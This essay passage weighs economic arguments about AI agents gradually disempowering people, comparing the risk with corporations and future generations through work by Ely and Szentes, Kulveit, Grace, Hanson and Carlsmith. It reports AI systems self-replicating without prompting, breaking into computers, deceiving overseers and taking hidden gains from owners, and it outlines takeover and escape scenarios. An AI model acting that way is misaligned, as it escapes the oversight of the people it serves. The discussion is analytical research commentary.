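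In the AI version, software makes that decision. Each machine runs a program with a number, h. The machine turns the first h units of its output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods, and it copies its program onto every machine it builds. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets. The best value of h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods.

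Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce 1.5 units. A normal machine makes one new machine and 0.5 units of goods. Then a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines and only 0.4 units of goods. If it gets the same electricity as the others, its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation. Starting at one machine in 10,000, they make up more than one in 100 after 50 generations. They become more common because they make more machines like themselves, not because they want to survive or dislike people.

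Prices can stop these machines from spreading if buyers can read the software. Buyers who know that a machine has h above 1 may pay nothing for its copies, so the firm that owns it has little reason to give it electricity, and the machine makes no more than one copy of itself. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices can keep the economy efficient and stable. If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so machines that copy themselves faster become more common.

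Ely and Szentes prove that even if buyers can see almost exactly how many copies a machine made, a machine can exceed the normal number by a small enough amount for its line to grow. Suppose the readings are off by at most 0.1 either way, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1.1 looks normal. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only if the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers then scrap all its copies, its line still grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. A machine that makes 1.02 copies is caught 2% of the time, and its line very slowly shrinks.

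The machines eventually become so numerous that each gets only enough electricity to replace itself, leaving nothing for people. This is the only stable outcome because no machine can then make more than one copy of itself, so no new type can spread faster.

The theorem describes where the economy ends up, not how soon. In the example, the best small deviation is guaranteed to grow by about 0.5% per generation. Readings ten times as accurate cut that to about 0.005%, so the number of faster copiers might take nearly 14,000 generations to double. The proof also assumes that errors become gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely and none were larger, a machine that made 1.01 copies would give a suspicious reading 5% of the time, and buyers could easily keep it out. Most real measurement errors follow the gradual pattern, so this assumption is reasonable.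 The assumption that nobody ever reinstalls the original software, even as the shops empty, is harder to accept.

Human workers don't normally pass on their own priorities to whatever they build. A lazy engineer can design a bad machine, but that machine doesn't then build worse ones. If machines copied their own software without anyone checking it, they would create a kind of risk that human workers and managers don't.

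### Whether selection makes AI selfish

Ely and Szentes borrow their idea of stability from biology, where natural selection has produced many selfish animals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would have a similar effect on AI, because firms and governments would choose the most effective systems, and those would tend to deceive people and seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and sell, so GPT-4 did not have to win computing power from other models before GPT-5 could be built.

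Boudry and Friederich argue that a competitive market doesn't have to favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators investigate accidents. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They acknowledge that engineers understand aircraft far better than AI systems, but point out that people bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but it didn't make the potatoes more selfish.

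Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision.

Their argument answers Hendrycks better than it answers Ely and Szentes, whose machines need no selfish motives. It does show that the most important assumption in Ely and Szentes's model is that machines choose the software for the next generation. When people install that software, they can remove a bad program whenever they find one, so the model would become more relevant if AI agents increasingly built and installed other AI agents.

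The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that could happen soon. Their paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry accepted the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) but thought ecosystem scenarios were further off than the three suggested. They replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeders can fail, because they can test only how a complex system behaves, and testing may miss a rare disaster. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Such copying removes one of the barriers that Boudry and Friederich rely on, though evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways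 that they pass on.

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

People could also lose influence even if every AI agent does what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. People influence these institutions by voting, striking or refusing to buy, but also because the institutions depend on their work. A town has coffee shops because its residents have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give most people a share of what the economy produced.

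If AI were better at everything, people could still find work, as many economists would argue, but it might pay too little to live on. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him because she can't copy herself, and typing would take time away from her cases. If a firm could run another copy of an AI lawyer for $1 an hour, and the copy typed as fast as the assistant, the firm wouldn't pay him $20. He might still find work, but at less than $1 an hour. Some people would keep their jobs because customers wanted a human nurse or a live pianist, though nobody knows how many such jobs there would be.

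Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct less and less of the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a version in which advanced AI respects human property and builds up its own wealth alongside people's. If the human economy grows by 2% a year, and an AI economy that starts at 1% of the total economy grows by 20%, then after 57 years people are three times as rich as before but have less than 1% of the total.

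Many people would happily accept three times their income, but it could still leave them less able to buy things in fixed supply, such as land. Over the same 57 years, the combined economy grows to about 330 times its original size. If the price of land rises in proportion, a family whose income has tripled can afford about a hundredth as much land as before. A family that owns its home may be fine, or very rich if it sells, but one that rents could have nowhere to live. Kulveit and colleagues call the harsher outcome absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

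A government could tax the AI economy and give the money to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, which has given rulers reason to educate and listen to them. States funded by oil need their citizens less and often give them less say. If AI companies paid the taxes and AI systems did the policing, every government might be in that position.

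Oil money hasn't had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Voting and good courts can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people still run the state. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these protections have never been tested in a country where hardly anyone's labour was needed. Companies could also spend money on weakening the protections, as tobacco firms spent decades influencing politicians and the public.

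*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because voters who lose their jobs may demand limits on AI long before they lose the vote, and a country with failing institutions may not be able to keep building data centres. The scenario is most plausible if life keeps improving for most people during the early stages, so that few see a reason to object.

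### Human owners in name only

Governments could require every company to have a human head, as Argentina's bill on automated companies reportedly would, but this might not keep people in charge. The head could sign the papers while an AI agent makes the decisions, and it would be very hard to prove that she hadn't made them herself. If the company makes 50,000 decisions a day and she can properly review only 50, she sees one in a thousand, and the agent probably chooses which ones.

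Most owners may want to run their businesses themselves and use AI for advice. A baker who loves baking has little reason to hand over her shop. But someone who cares only about money could have AI agents start ten thousand bakeries and reinvest the profits in ten thousand more businesses. As in the steel and robot example, even if few owners did this, they could eventually own most of the economy. Competition would also put pressure on the baker. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't.

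An owner in name only still has the legal right to take profits, sell the company or shut it down. Nobody could do any of these in Alexander's final stage. But a company that serves nobody could look very healthy, so she may not use her rights in time. Alexander also described a ride-sharing app with no owner. It would take payment in cryptocurrency and pay a bounty to anyone who lent it computing power, so a government could not stop it by arresting its programmer.

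Alexander didn't expect an ascended economy to happen. He thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around it, and that the real future would be stranger than his story. His scenario requires AI to become good enough to run everything, but slowly enough for companies to adopt it one at a time.

If it does happen slowly, people could watch for it by tracking the share of an economy's output that they consume. A fall in that share would be an ambiguous warning. Chinese households consume only about 40% of their country's output, a far smaller share than American households do, largely because China invests so much. That investment has given people homes and railways, but it has also produced empty apartment blocks. It can take decades to tell whether an investment benefits people, and an automated economy could grow enormously in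 that time.

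## Whether corporations and future generations pose the same risk

Some critics argue that powerful organisations that nobody fully controls are not new. Companies have pursued profit on a scale beyond any one person since at least the seventeenth century, and people have survived them. Other critics compare AI systems with our descendants, who will also take over the economy and may also want things we don't. Both comparisons are versions of the parity objection, and they are harder to answer than the comparison with a single fund manager, because a corporation is more powerful than any individual and future generations will eventually hold all the power that people now have.

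### Corporations in place of AI

In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies how AI might develop, wrote out the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival and then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Her version, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, runs roughly as follows ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because that is useful and profitable.
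2. A very capable corporation's goals are likely to be disastrous for people. Human values are hard to turn into a goal, whereas "maximise revenue" is easy to set and works well for a while.
3. Such corporations could take control of the future from people, either suddenly or by steadily gathering money and power.
4. The future will therefore very likely be bad.

Grace thinks this reasoning points to real problems with corporations, but few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. If the reasoning fails for corporations, it may fail for AI too. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. She argues that anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

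It is fair to ask for more than a warning that AI systems may pursue the wrong goals, since corporations already do that. A better argument would be that AI systems may pursue the wrong goals without people's help, but somebody has to show that they won't need that help.

Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. In one of her scenarios, AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People buy huge amounts from Amazon and often wonder whether they buy too much, but killing everyone never seems to be the best way to increase sales. A retailer run by people could do much the same damage.

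*What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to states and corporations. It says that these already reason better than the smartest individual, could live forever, and have enslaved and murdered millions of people. The post suggests that the biggest difference between them and AI may be "not of kind but of quantity". A commenter replied that states and corporations rely on people and so have no reason to get rid of them, that they are full of competing factions, and that other states and corporations keep them in check.

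### Employees who can refuse

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, develops the point about relying on people by imagining an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything, including people, into them. Even a callous tobacco company consists entirely of people, who might resist being turned into paperclips. Employees' interests also differ from the company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit.

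Employees can also report crimes. Suppose a criminal scheme needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 people, it is less than 2%. Suppose instead that 200 copies of one AI model do the work and all make the same choice. If the model has a 2% chance of reporting the scheme, there is a 98% chance that none of the copies will.

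Copying could also make a scheme impossible. A crooked manager who is refused can ask other people until someone agrees, but if a developer has trained the model to refuse, every copy will refuse. Real copies fall between these extremes. Identical copies disagreed in the investment-fund experiment, but teams of agents in the insider-trading experiment were a poor check on one another.

A defender of the parity objection can reply that people often go along with corporate wrongdoing too. The Dutch East India Company, Javier Milei's model for his AI companies, conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the nutmeg trade, and its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests, and the evidence came from outside researchers. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened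 millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, and some who reported this said the bank fired them for it.

All these people could have refused, at least in principle, but they were harming other people, not themselves. Employees would be much less likely to help with a plan that would kill them and their families, so a company made of people is poorly suited to causing human extinction. But employees of ordinary companies help cause slower harms, such as pollution, every day. Their ability to refuse therefore distinguishes corporations from AI much more for sudden catastrophes than for most of the economic harms that AI agents might do.

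### Why a large staff is not a superhuman mind

Grace's argument also treats corporations as more capable than people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts this only in a limited sense. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that surpass people by thinking faster, by thinking better, and by combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the last kind.

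Combining minds works well when a job splits into parts, as with designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do as well as Boeing. But it works badly when the job needs one very good judgement. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company would not have played far above the level of its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

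Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve and a company always uses the best one. The best of 100 ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. With a hundred times as many employees, the company's best idea is therefore only about 50% further above the average. Even that gain depends on managers hearing about the idea and recognising that it is the best. *The UFAI among us*, an early post comparing corporations with unfriendly AI, observes that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

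Hiring more people doesn't make a board think faster, and large companies move slowly, which gives governments time to respond to them. An AI system could gain from faster hardware and better training as well as from more copies. This difference matters only if greater ability brings greater power, and Grace doubts that it always does. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. This is useful evidence against assuming that the cleverest party always wins, but it comes from people who think at similar speeds and can't copy themselves.

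### Why companies stop growing

The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profit gives a firm a powerful reason to keep expanding. Hadfield and Koh use his remark to ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything. The best-known answer, which Ronald Coase gave in 1937, is that firms do a job themselves when that costs less than buying it in the market. Both options have costs beyond the job itself.

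Suppose a bakery spends $3 on supervision and paperwork for each delivery its own staff make. If it uses a courier instead, it spends $2 on finding one, agreeing terms and checking the bill. If the driving itself costs the same either way, the bakery uses the courier. If AI cuts the bakery's own cost to $1 and the cost of using a courier to $1.50, the bakery will make its own deliveries and grow. If AI cuts the cost of using a courier to 50 cents, the bakery will stay small.

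Hadfield and Koh think the limits on how large human firms can grow seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. People communicate slowly and know a great deal that they can't put into words. Most also dislike work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers may be able to train them not to shirk.

An AI-run firm might also have a new reason to grow. Its agents produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to all of them, so the largest firm might improve its agents fastest. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which AI makes it cheaper to keep many different skills in one organisation, while separate markets come to need similar skills. At a certain point, the economy changes abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each span many industries.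 Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

Two more recent papers give reasons to doubt that AI will lead to giant firms. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that automating search, contracts and monitoring moves the boundary between firms and markets, and the bakery example shows that it could move either way. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that the best structure for a firm also depends on how quickly its knowledge goes out of date, so low coordination costs alone don't determine whether firms will become giant.

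AI-run firms may also have their own limits. Colleagues in a human firm trade favours, but an agent trained only to serve as many customers as possible has no obvious reason to spend time helping another agent. Haupt and colleagues found that learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts, which suggests that cooperation between AI agents isn't automatic. Copies of one model can also share its mistakes, as Claudius and its AI boss apparently did, so a company staffed by copies might grow very quickly and then fail everywhere at once.

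Nobody has yet seen a large company run by AI agents, so the argument that one could grow without limit is speculative. If it is right, we can learn little about AI from the history of corporations. People have survived large companies partly because other organisations could match them. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies. A government would find it harder to restrain a company that could add thousands of capable managers by renting more computers, unless the government could do the same.

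### A trend older than AI

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues' account of people gradually losing influence to AI say that much of it describes a trend older than AI. Even a majority of citizens in a democracy already couldn't make a particular company switch off a particular data centre, because the company has legal rights and passing a law takes time. Long before language models, large companies influenced politicians, and bureaucracies made decisions that nobody seemed to control. On this view, AI at most speeds up a loss of influence that wealth and bureaucracy were already causing.

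The usual reply is that bureaucracies have so far needed people to run them. A tax office can do only what its staff can think of and are willing to carry out. If the office replaces its thousand clerks with software one at a time, each replacement slightly weakens the clerks' power to strike, and the last one ends it. An office that needs nobody is different in kind from one that needs a few people, even though no single replacement looks different in kind from the one before.

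The complaint still has some merit, because people could address the harms it identifies without waiting for better AI. Stricter lobbying rules would help a voter who has lost influence to corporate lobbyists, whether or not the lobbyists use AI.

### Hanson's case that we fear the future

Corporations exist alongside us, but the economist Robin Hanson also compares AI with the people who will come after us. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as a suspect outsider because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument along these lines:

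1. People fear future AI systems more than future humans. They think that AI systems are more likely to kill people or seize their property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Hanson defends this premise by arguing that AI systems will be more like us than critics expect, and that future people will be less like us.

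Hanson expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems, whose values will be "roughly chosen" by those organisations and their customers. The organisations test their systems because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment the systems cause. When a system has the wrong values, its makers and customers suffer most of the harm. He thinks the worst failures would look like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

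That fits Claudius, whose owner paid for its giveaways. It doesn't fit price-fixing or pollution, where outsiders suffer most of the harm and the firm may be pleased with the results. Hanson would deal with such cases by extending liability law and perhaps requiring insurance. Those remedies are sensible, but relying on them means accepting that makers and customers may not choose values that suit everyone else.

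Hanson also denies that people refrain from robbing one another mainly out of kindness. Working adults could band together, kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks the main reasons they don't are that the law would punish them, others would condemn them, and people who joined one such grab might become the targets of the next. AI systems would fit into roles designed for humans and face similar pressures.

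Most working adults have parents and expect to grow old, so they have personal reasons to protect retirees. AI systems don't retire and lack these reasons, which makes the example less reassuring than it looks. The threat of punishment also deters only actors with something to lose, and it is unclear whether AI agents have anything to lose.

Hanson does expect AI systems to keep some gains for themselves, as managers can when owners can't see what they are doing. Economists call these gains agency rents. An AI system might collect them when its owners can't follow its work, and the owners would have to offer it incentives, as they do with managers. Hanson says the economics literature on agency rents has so far offered no support for the fear that these rents would grow as AI systems became more intelligent than their owners. But economists have mostly studied people working for other people,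 so they have had no chance to observe a very large gap in intelligence.

A LessWrong commentary on the essay contains a similar objection. Hanson acknowledges that AI systems might deceive people when they can get away with it, but says the same is true of humans, which is why we test them and watch them closely. According to the commentary, methods that work on deceptive people may fail on a much more capable system, and values that are only roughly right may not be good enough for such a system.

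### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little support for his claim that AI systems will resemble people. Developers may train a system to fit into the human economy without giving it human-like values. A polite and punctual employee may not care about the firm, and a system trained to be useful could be even further from caring. Carlsmith also questions whether laws that protect people would still work if AI systems held most of the physical power. He adds that fear of those who differ from us isn't always prejudice, since it is reasonable to want to keep someone who likes murdering people out of power.

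A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on another point, arguing that intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but never try because they don't think of themselves as one side. AI systems might not unite either. An AI organising a revolt would have to reveal its plans to others, any of which might report it. The vending-machine agents support this view, since they broke their truces whenever that was profitable. But AI agents can do harm without uniting against people. For example, trading agents can crash a market just by reacting to the same news.

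Hanson bases his claim about future people on how much culture shapes what people value. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and he expects the pace to increase more than fiftyfold over the next century or so. If it increased fiftyfold, someone who lived another 40 years would see as much change as 2,000 years would bring at today's pace. So even without AI, people might grow old among powerful strangers whose values appalled them.

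Carlsmith doubts some of this, but asks what would follow if our descendants' values would horrify us even after we had fully understood them and thought them over. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer it more firmly, rather than to worry less about AI.

Hanson answers that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even beings who wanted only to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. It would be better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after careful thought, would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have changed his mind, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. This defence of change works only if people's values improve partly through reasoning, and Hanson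 thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values have changed.

Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with one generation controlling the values of the next, and in his next essay he credits Hanson with identifying a real problem. Lawyers have dealt with a smaller version of it for centuries. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, an owner could leave the final ownership of property undecided for no longer than the lifetime of somebody already alive plus 21 years. This gave people some say over what happened after their death but limited their control over later generations.

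### Whether biology limits human values

Ben Garfinkel, who researches the governance of AI, agrees with part of Hanson's view. He doubts that any generation chooses the future as long as competition is strong or values drift at random. For example, nobody decided that humanity should take up farming, which harmed equality and health. People's values changed largely because technology and the economy had changed first. So we may never have had the control over the long-run future that AI might take from us.

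Garfinkel nevertheless sees a reason to worry about AI in particular. Human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and AI systems need not share those biases. He thinks the outcome could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers. Hanson replies that culture already allows people an enormous range of values. He accepts that AI systems could in principle hold any values, but expects them to take on roles close to human ones in the shorter run.

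Hanson and Garfinkel disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson's reply covers the early decades and Garfinkel's worry extends beyond them. Human cultures also face a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's instincts. The Shakers, an American religious movement, gave up sex and had to rely on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Once AI can do people's work, an economy could keep growing under a culture that kept people neither productive nor alive.

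This limit has protected humanity as a whole, but it has often failed to protect particular groups. Caribbean sugar planters needed people to cut the cane, but they worked enslaved people to death and bought others to replace them.

Future managers will also share our bodily needs. A fund manager's great-granddaughter may find our ethics absurd, and may even want money for its own sake, but she will have to eat and breathe. In December 1952 a smog in London killed thousands of people, and in 1956 Parliament, whose members had breathed the same air, passed a Clean Air Act. An AI agent running a power company would need electricity and cooling, but it could keep operating through a smog that killed its customers. It would clean the air only if its training, its owner or the law gave it a reason to. This is probably the difference between AI systems and future people that matters most to an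 economy, and it doesn't depend on AI systems being hostile or unusually clever.

### Two conclusions from parity

Even a perfect comparison would show only that two risks are equal, not how large they are. If corporations or future people are as dangerous as AI, one person may conclude that we worry too much about AI, and another that we worry too little about corporations or future people.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but also great good, and predicts that the rise of machines will be very different from the nightmare most people imagine. Kuipers (2012) compares AI with corporations to draw attention to corporations. He thinks the risk of robots taking over the world is very small, but wants society to make sure that corporations behave as responsible members of it.

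Arbital argues that having lived with corporations doesn't show that a more capable system would be harmless. It also argues that calling corporations the real danger changes the subject, unless one has already shown that AI is harmless or very unlikely to be dangerous.

The human record also looks worse when governments are included. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that a fair comparison should include them because they are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Corporations may look safer partly because governments don't allow them to have such weapons.

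Survival so far is weak evidence of safety. If nuclear-armed governments had a 1% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, they would still have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. If corporations had a 0.1% chance each year, they would have had a 67% chance of getting through four centuries. These records make very high annual risks unlikely, but they can't rule out risks that would be worrying over the next hundred years.

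The total risk also depends on whether AI-run companies would replace human-run ones or operate alongside them. If human-run companies had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance over a century would be about 10%. Adding AI-run companies with the same risk would raise it to about 18%, if the two risks were independent. If AI-run companies replaced human-run ones completely, it would stay at about 10%. Anyone who dismisses the risk from AI because it is equal to the risk from humans therefore has to show that AI won't add to the existing risk, and that the existing risk is acceptable.

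The two conclusions also lead to different policies. If people exaggerate the danger of AI, governments can treat an AI-run company like any other. If people underestimate the danger of companies, equal treatment would mean stricter rules for all companies. For example, capital and insurance requirements would apply to any company that could do more damage than it could pay for, whether a person or an AI agent ran it.

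## Whether the answer depends on people having lost sight of their goals

An AI agent that pursued only profit would look less alarming if the people it replaced also wanted only profit. In Scott Alexander's example of a battery company, everyone had some other purpose, such as a yacht or a comfortable retirement, and replacing them seemed to remove that purpose. But if human traders and managers already chase profit for its own sake, they have no such purpose to lose, and AI agents would not differ from them in kind.

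This argument requires that people in business have permanently lost sight of what they wanted money for, because someone who might recover her goals isn't equivalent to software that never had any. The argument also covers only goals. Unlike a manager, an agent would still have no career to lose, and a firm could run thousands of copies of it.

### An old complaint about money

The complaint behind the argument goes back more than 2,300 years to Aristotle's *Politics*, which distinguished two ways of getting wealth. Someone running a household acquires food and tools to use them, and can have enough, because a tool is worth having only while there is work for it. A trader uses money to get more money, and no amount is enough because the amount is itself the goal. Aristotle mentioned King Midas, who had nothing to eat because he turned everything set before him into gold. He thought people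 confused the two ways of getting wealth because both involve the same property and because people are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well".

His distinction suggests asking people how much money would be enough. The test is imperfect, because a philanthropist trying to end malaria could use almost any sum without having lost sight of her goal.

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, expected the problem to go away as people grew richer. He predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off within a century, and might need to work only fifteen hours a week. They would then be free to regard the love of money for its own sake, rather than for what it makes possible, as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He described a man who doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. He also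 quoted a Lewis Carroll story in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000 but agrees to wait another year for £4,000. The bill has been doubling like this for years, and the customer expects the tailor to keep waiting until he dies. The firms in the steel and robot loop would behave like this tailor, but they could go on indefinitely because they need never die.

Keynes thought greed had to stay respectable for at least another hundred years, because it built up the capital that would make everyone rich. That works only if people can be greedy for a century without forgetting the purpose. The hundred years are nearly over. Living standards in Britain and America have risen about as much as he predicted, but full-time workers still work far more than the fifteen hours a week he expected. They may have lost sight of their goals, or they may want things he didn't foresee, such as heart surgery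 and flights to see their grandchildren. He also acknowledged that the desire to be better off than other people might have no limit.

The claim that business has lost sight of its goals could mean that individuals have forgotten what they wanted money for, that they remember but work and invest through institutions that don't act on those purposes, or that those who do act on them lose out to competitors. The evidence is different for each claim, and an AI agent would change different things in each case.

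### Whether people forget what money is for

One reader of *Ascended Economy?* commented that nobody ever says they have enough money and stops. Others replied that Andrew Carnegie stopped and spent his last 18 years giving his fortune away, and that Bill Gates had turned to philanthropy. Another thought that some rich people retire, and that probably only a minority keep going because they enjoy making money as a game.

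These replies refute "nobody", but another comment raises a complication. Small-business owners who have made enough money sell up and retire, and the firm carries on under someone who hasn't had enough yet. So even if most people know when to stop, those in charge at any moment will disproportionately be people who don't.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes how people might lose sight of their goals. Value capture begins when someone whose values are rich, or still forming, is in a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number. The simpler version then comes to dominate her decisions, and she never adapts it to her own circumstances. Nguyen gives the example of a couple who wore step-counting wristbands on a long European holiday and wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps. He guesses that they never consciously decided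 that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Some people openly change their goals, like someone who took a job for enjoyment and now cares only about the pay. Others still describe their goals as they did before but judge every decision by a number. A fund manager might sincerely say that she works for teachers' retirement while choosing each investment by its effect on this quarter's return. Asking her what she wants wouldn't reveal the problem. But a manager who regularly checks whether her quarterly target still serves the teachers, and changes it when it doesn't, hasn't been captured by it.

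Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often read about a school's mission or visited it, and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school, as the rankings defined it.

Studies of investors suggest that many people have not lost sight of goals other than profit. *What Do Shareholders Want?*, a management economics paper, reports a survey experiment on how Americans would tell firms to weigh profit against benefits to customers. Only 7% would vote for pure profit maximisation. The median person would give up 44 cents of profit for $1 of benefit to customers, and the median stock owner would give up 27 cents.

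Hirst, Kastiel and Kricheli-Katz (2023) tested 279 people with real money at stake. They report in ProMarket that participants were willing on average to give up between $176 and $253 of a $1,000 return, depending on the social cause. About 32% wouldn't give up even $10. Some of these people may have wanted the money for their children or preferred to choose their own charities, so they aren't necessarily like Aristotle's traders.

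This evidence makes it unlikely that the people whose money fund managers invest have generally forgotten what they care about, though it doesn't show what the managers themselves want at work, where a number measures their success every quarter. *Investor Democracy* describes an experiment in which 49 randomly selected members of a large Dutch pension fund spent three days discussing sustainable investing with one another and hearing from experts. The discussion didn't change how much return they would give up to invest sustainably. If they had merely lost sight of what they cared about, three days of reminders might have changed their answers. Investors' concerns do change, however. In a survey of 2,653 American investors by Stanford Graduate School of Business and the Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, concern about environmental matters had fallen in every age group.

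### Whether institutions act on what people want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Lost Purposes*, argues that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves. Someone who drives to a supermarket for chocolate and finds none doesn't stand in the car park opening and closing the car door. An organisation might end up paying people to do that, because it can reward only what it can measure today, and it's easy to count how often a door is opened. One Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and the officials above it didn't look too closely because they also wanted to report success. This could happen even if everyone involved remembered what shoes are for.

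Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describe a similar gap between shareholders and the companies they own. Someone who buys an electric car to reduce pollution presumably still cares about pollution when she buys shares. If she would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution, she should want her company to do the same. Milton Friedman's followers would reply that companies should make money and leave shareholders to do good with it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable gifts, which shareholders can make as well as companies can, but not for harm that is hard to undo. If cleaning up the same pollution afterwards costs $400, an extra $100 in dividends won't pay for it.

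In their model, each shareholder counts damage to outsiders at a fraction of its cost. Suppose a company can make 100 million with a dirty process that does 30 million of damage, or 90 million with a clean one. A shareholder who counts the damage at more than a third of its cost votes for the clean process. But in the model she also feels no responsibility for decisions she had no part in, so she will pay full price for shares in a dirty company. A bidder could therefore buy the clean company for 95 million, switch to the dirty process and gain 5 million. Each small shareholder might sell, knowing that her refusal alone wouldn't stop the takeover.

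Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, add that court decisions have helped keep share value as the standard for judging companies. Fox and Patel (2026), in *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, ask whether investors who would accept lower returns affect firms under existing law. According to a summary by Altiorem, Fox and Patel conclude that these investors have little effect, whether they vote, influence managers' incentives or choose shares that suit their values.

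If institutions are the problem, an AI agent that maximises the share price might make much the same decisions as the manager it replaces. But the shareholders would still have their own goals and could change the agent's instructions to fit them. Replacing the manager would do much more harm if the shareholders also lost the power to change those instructions.

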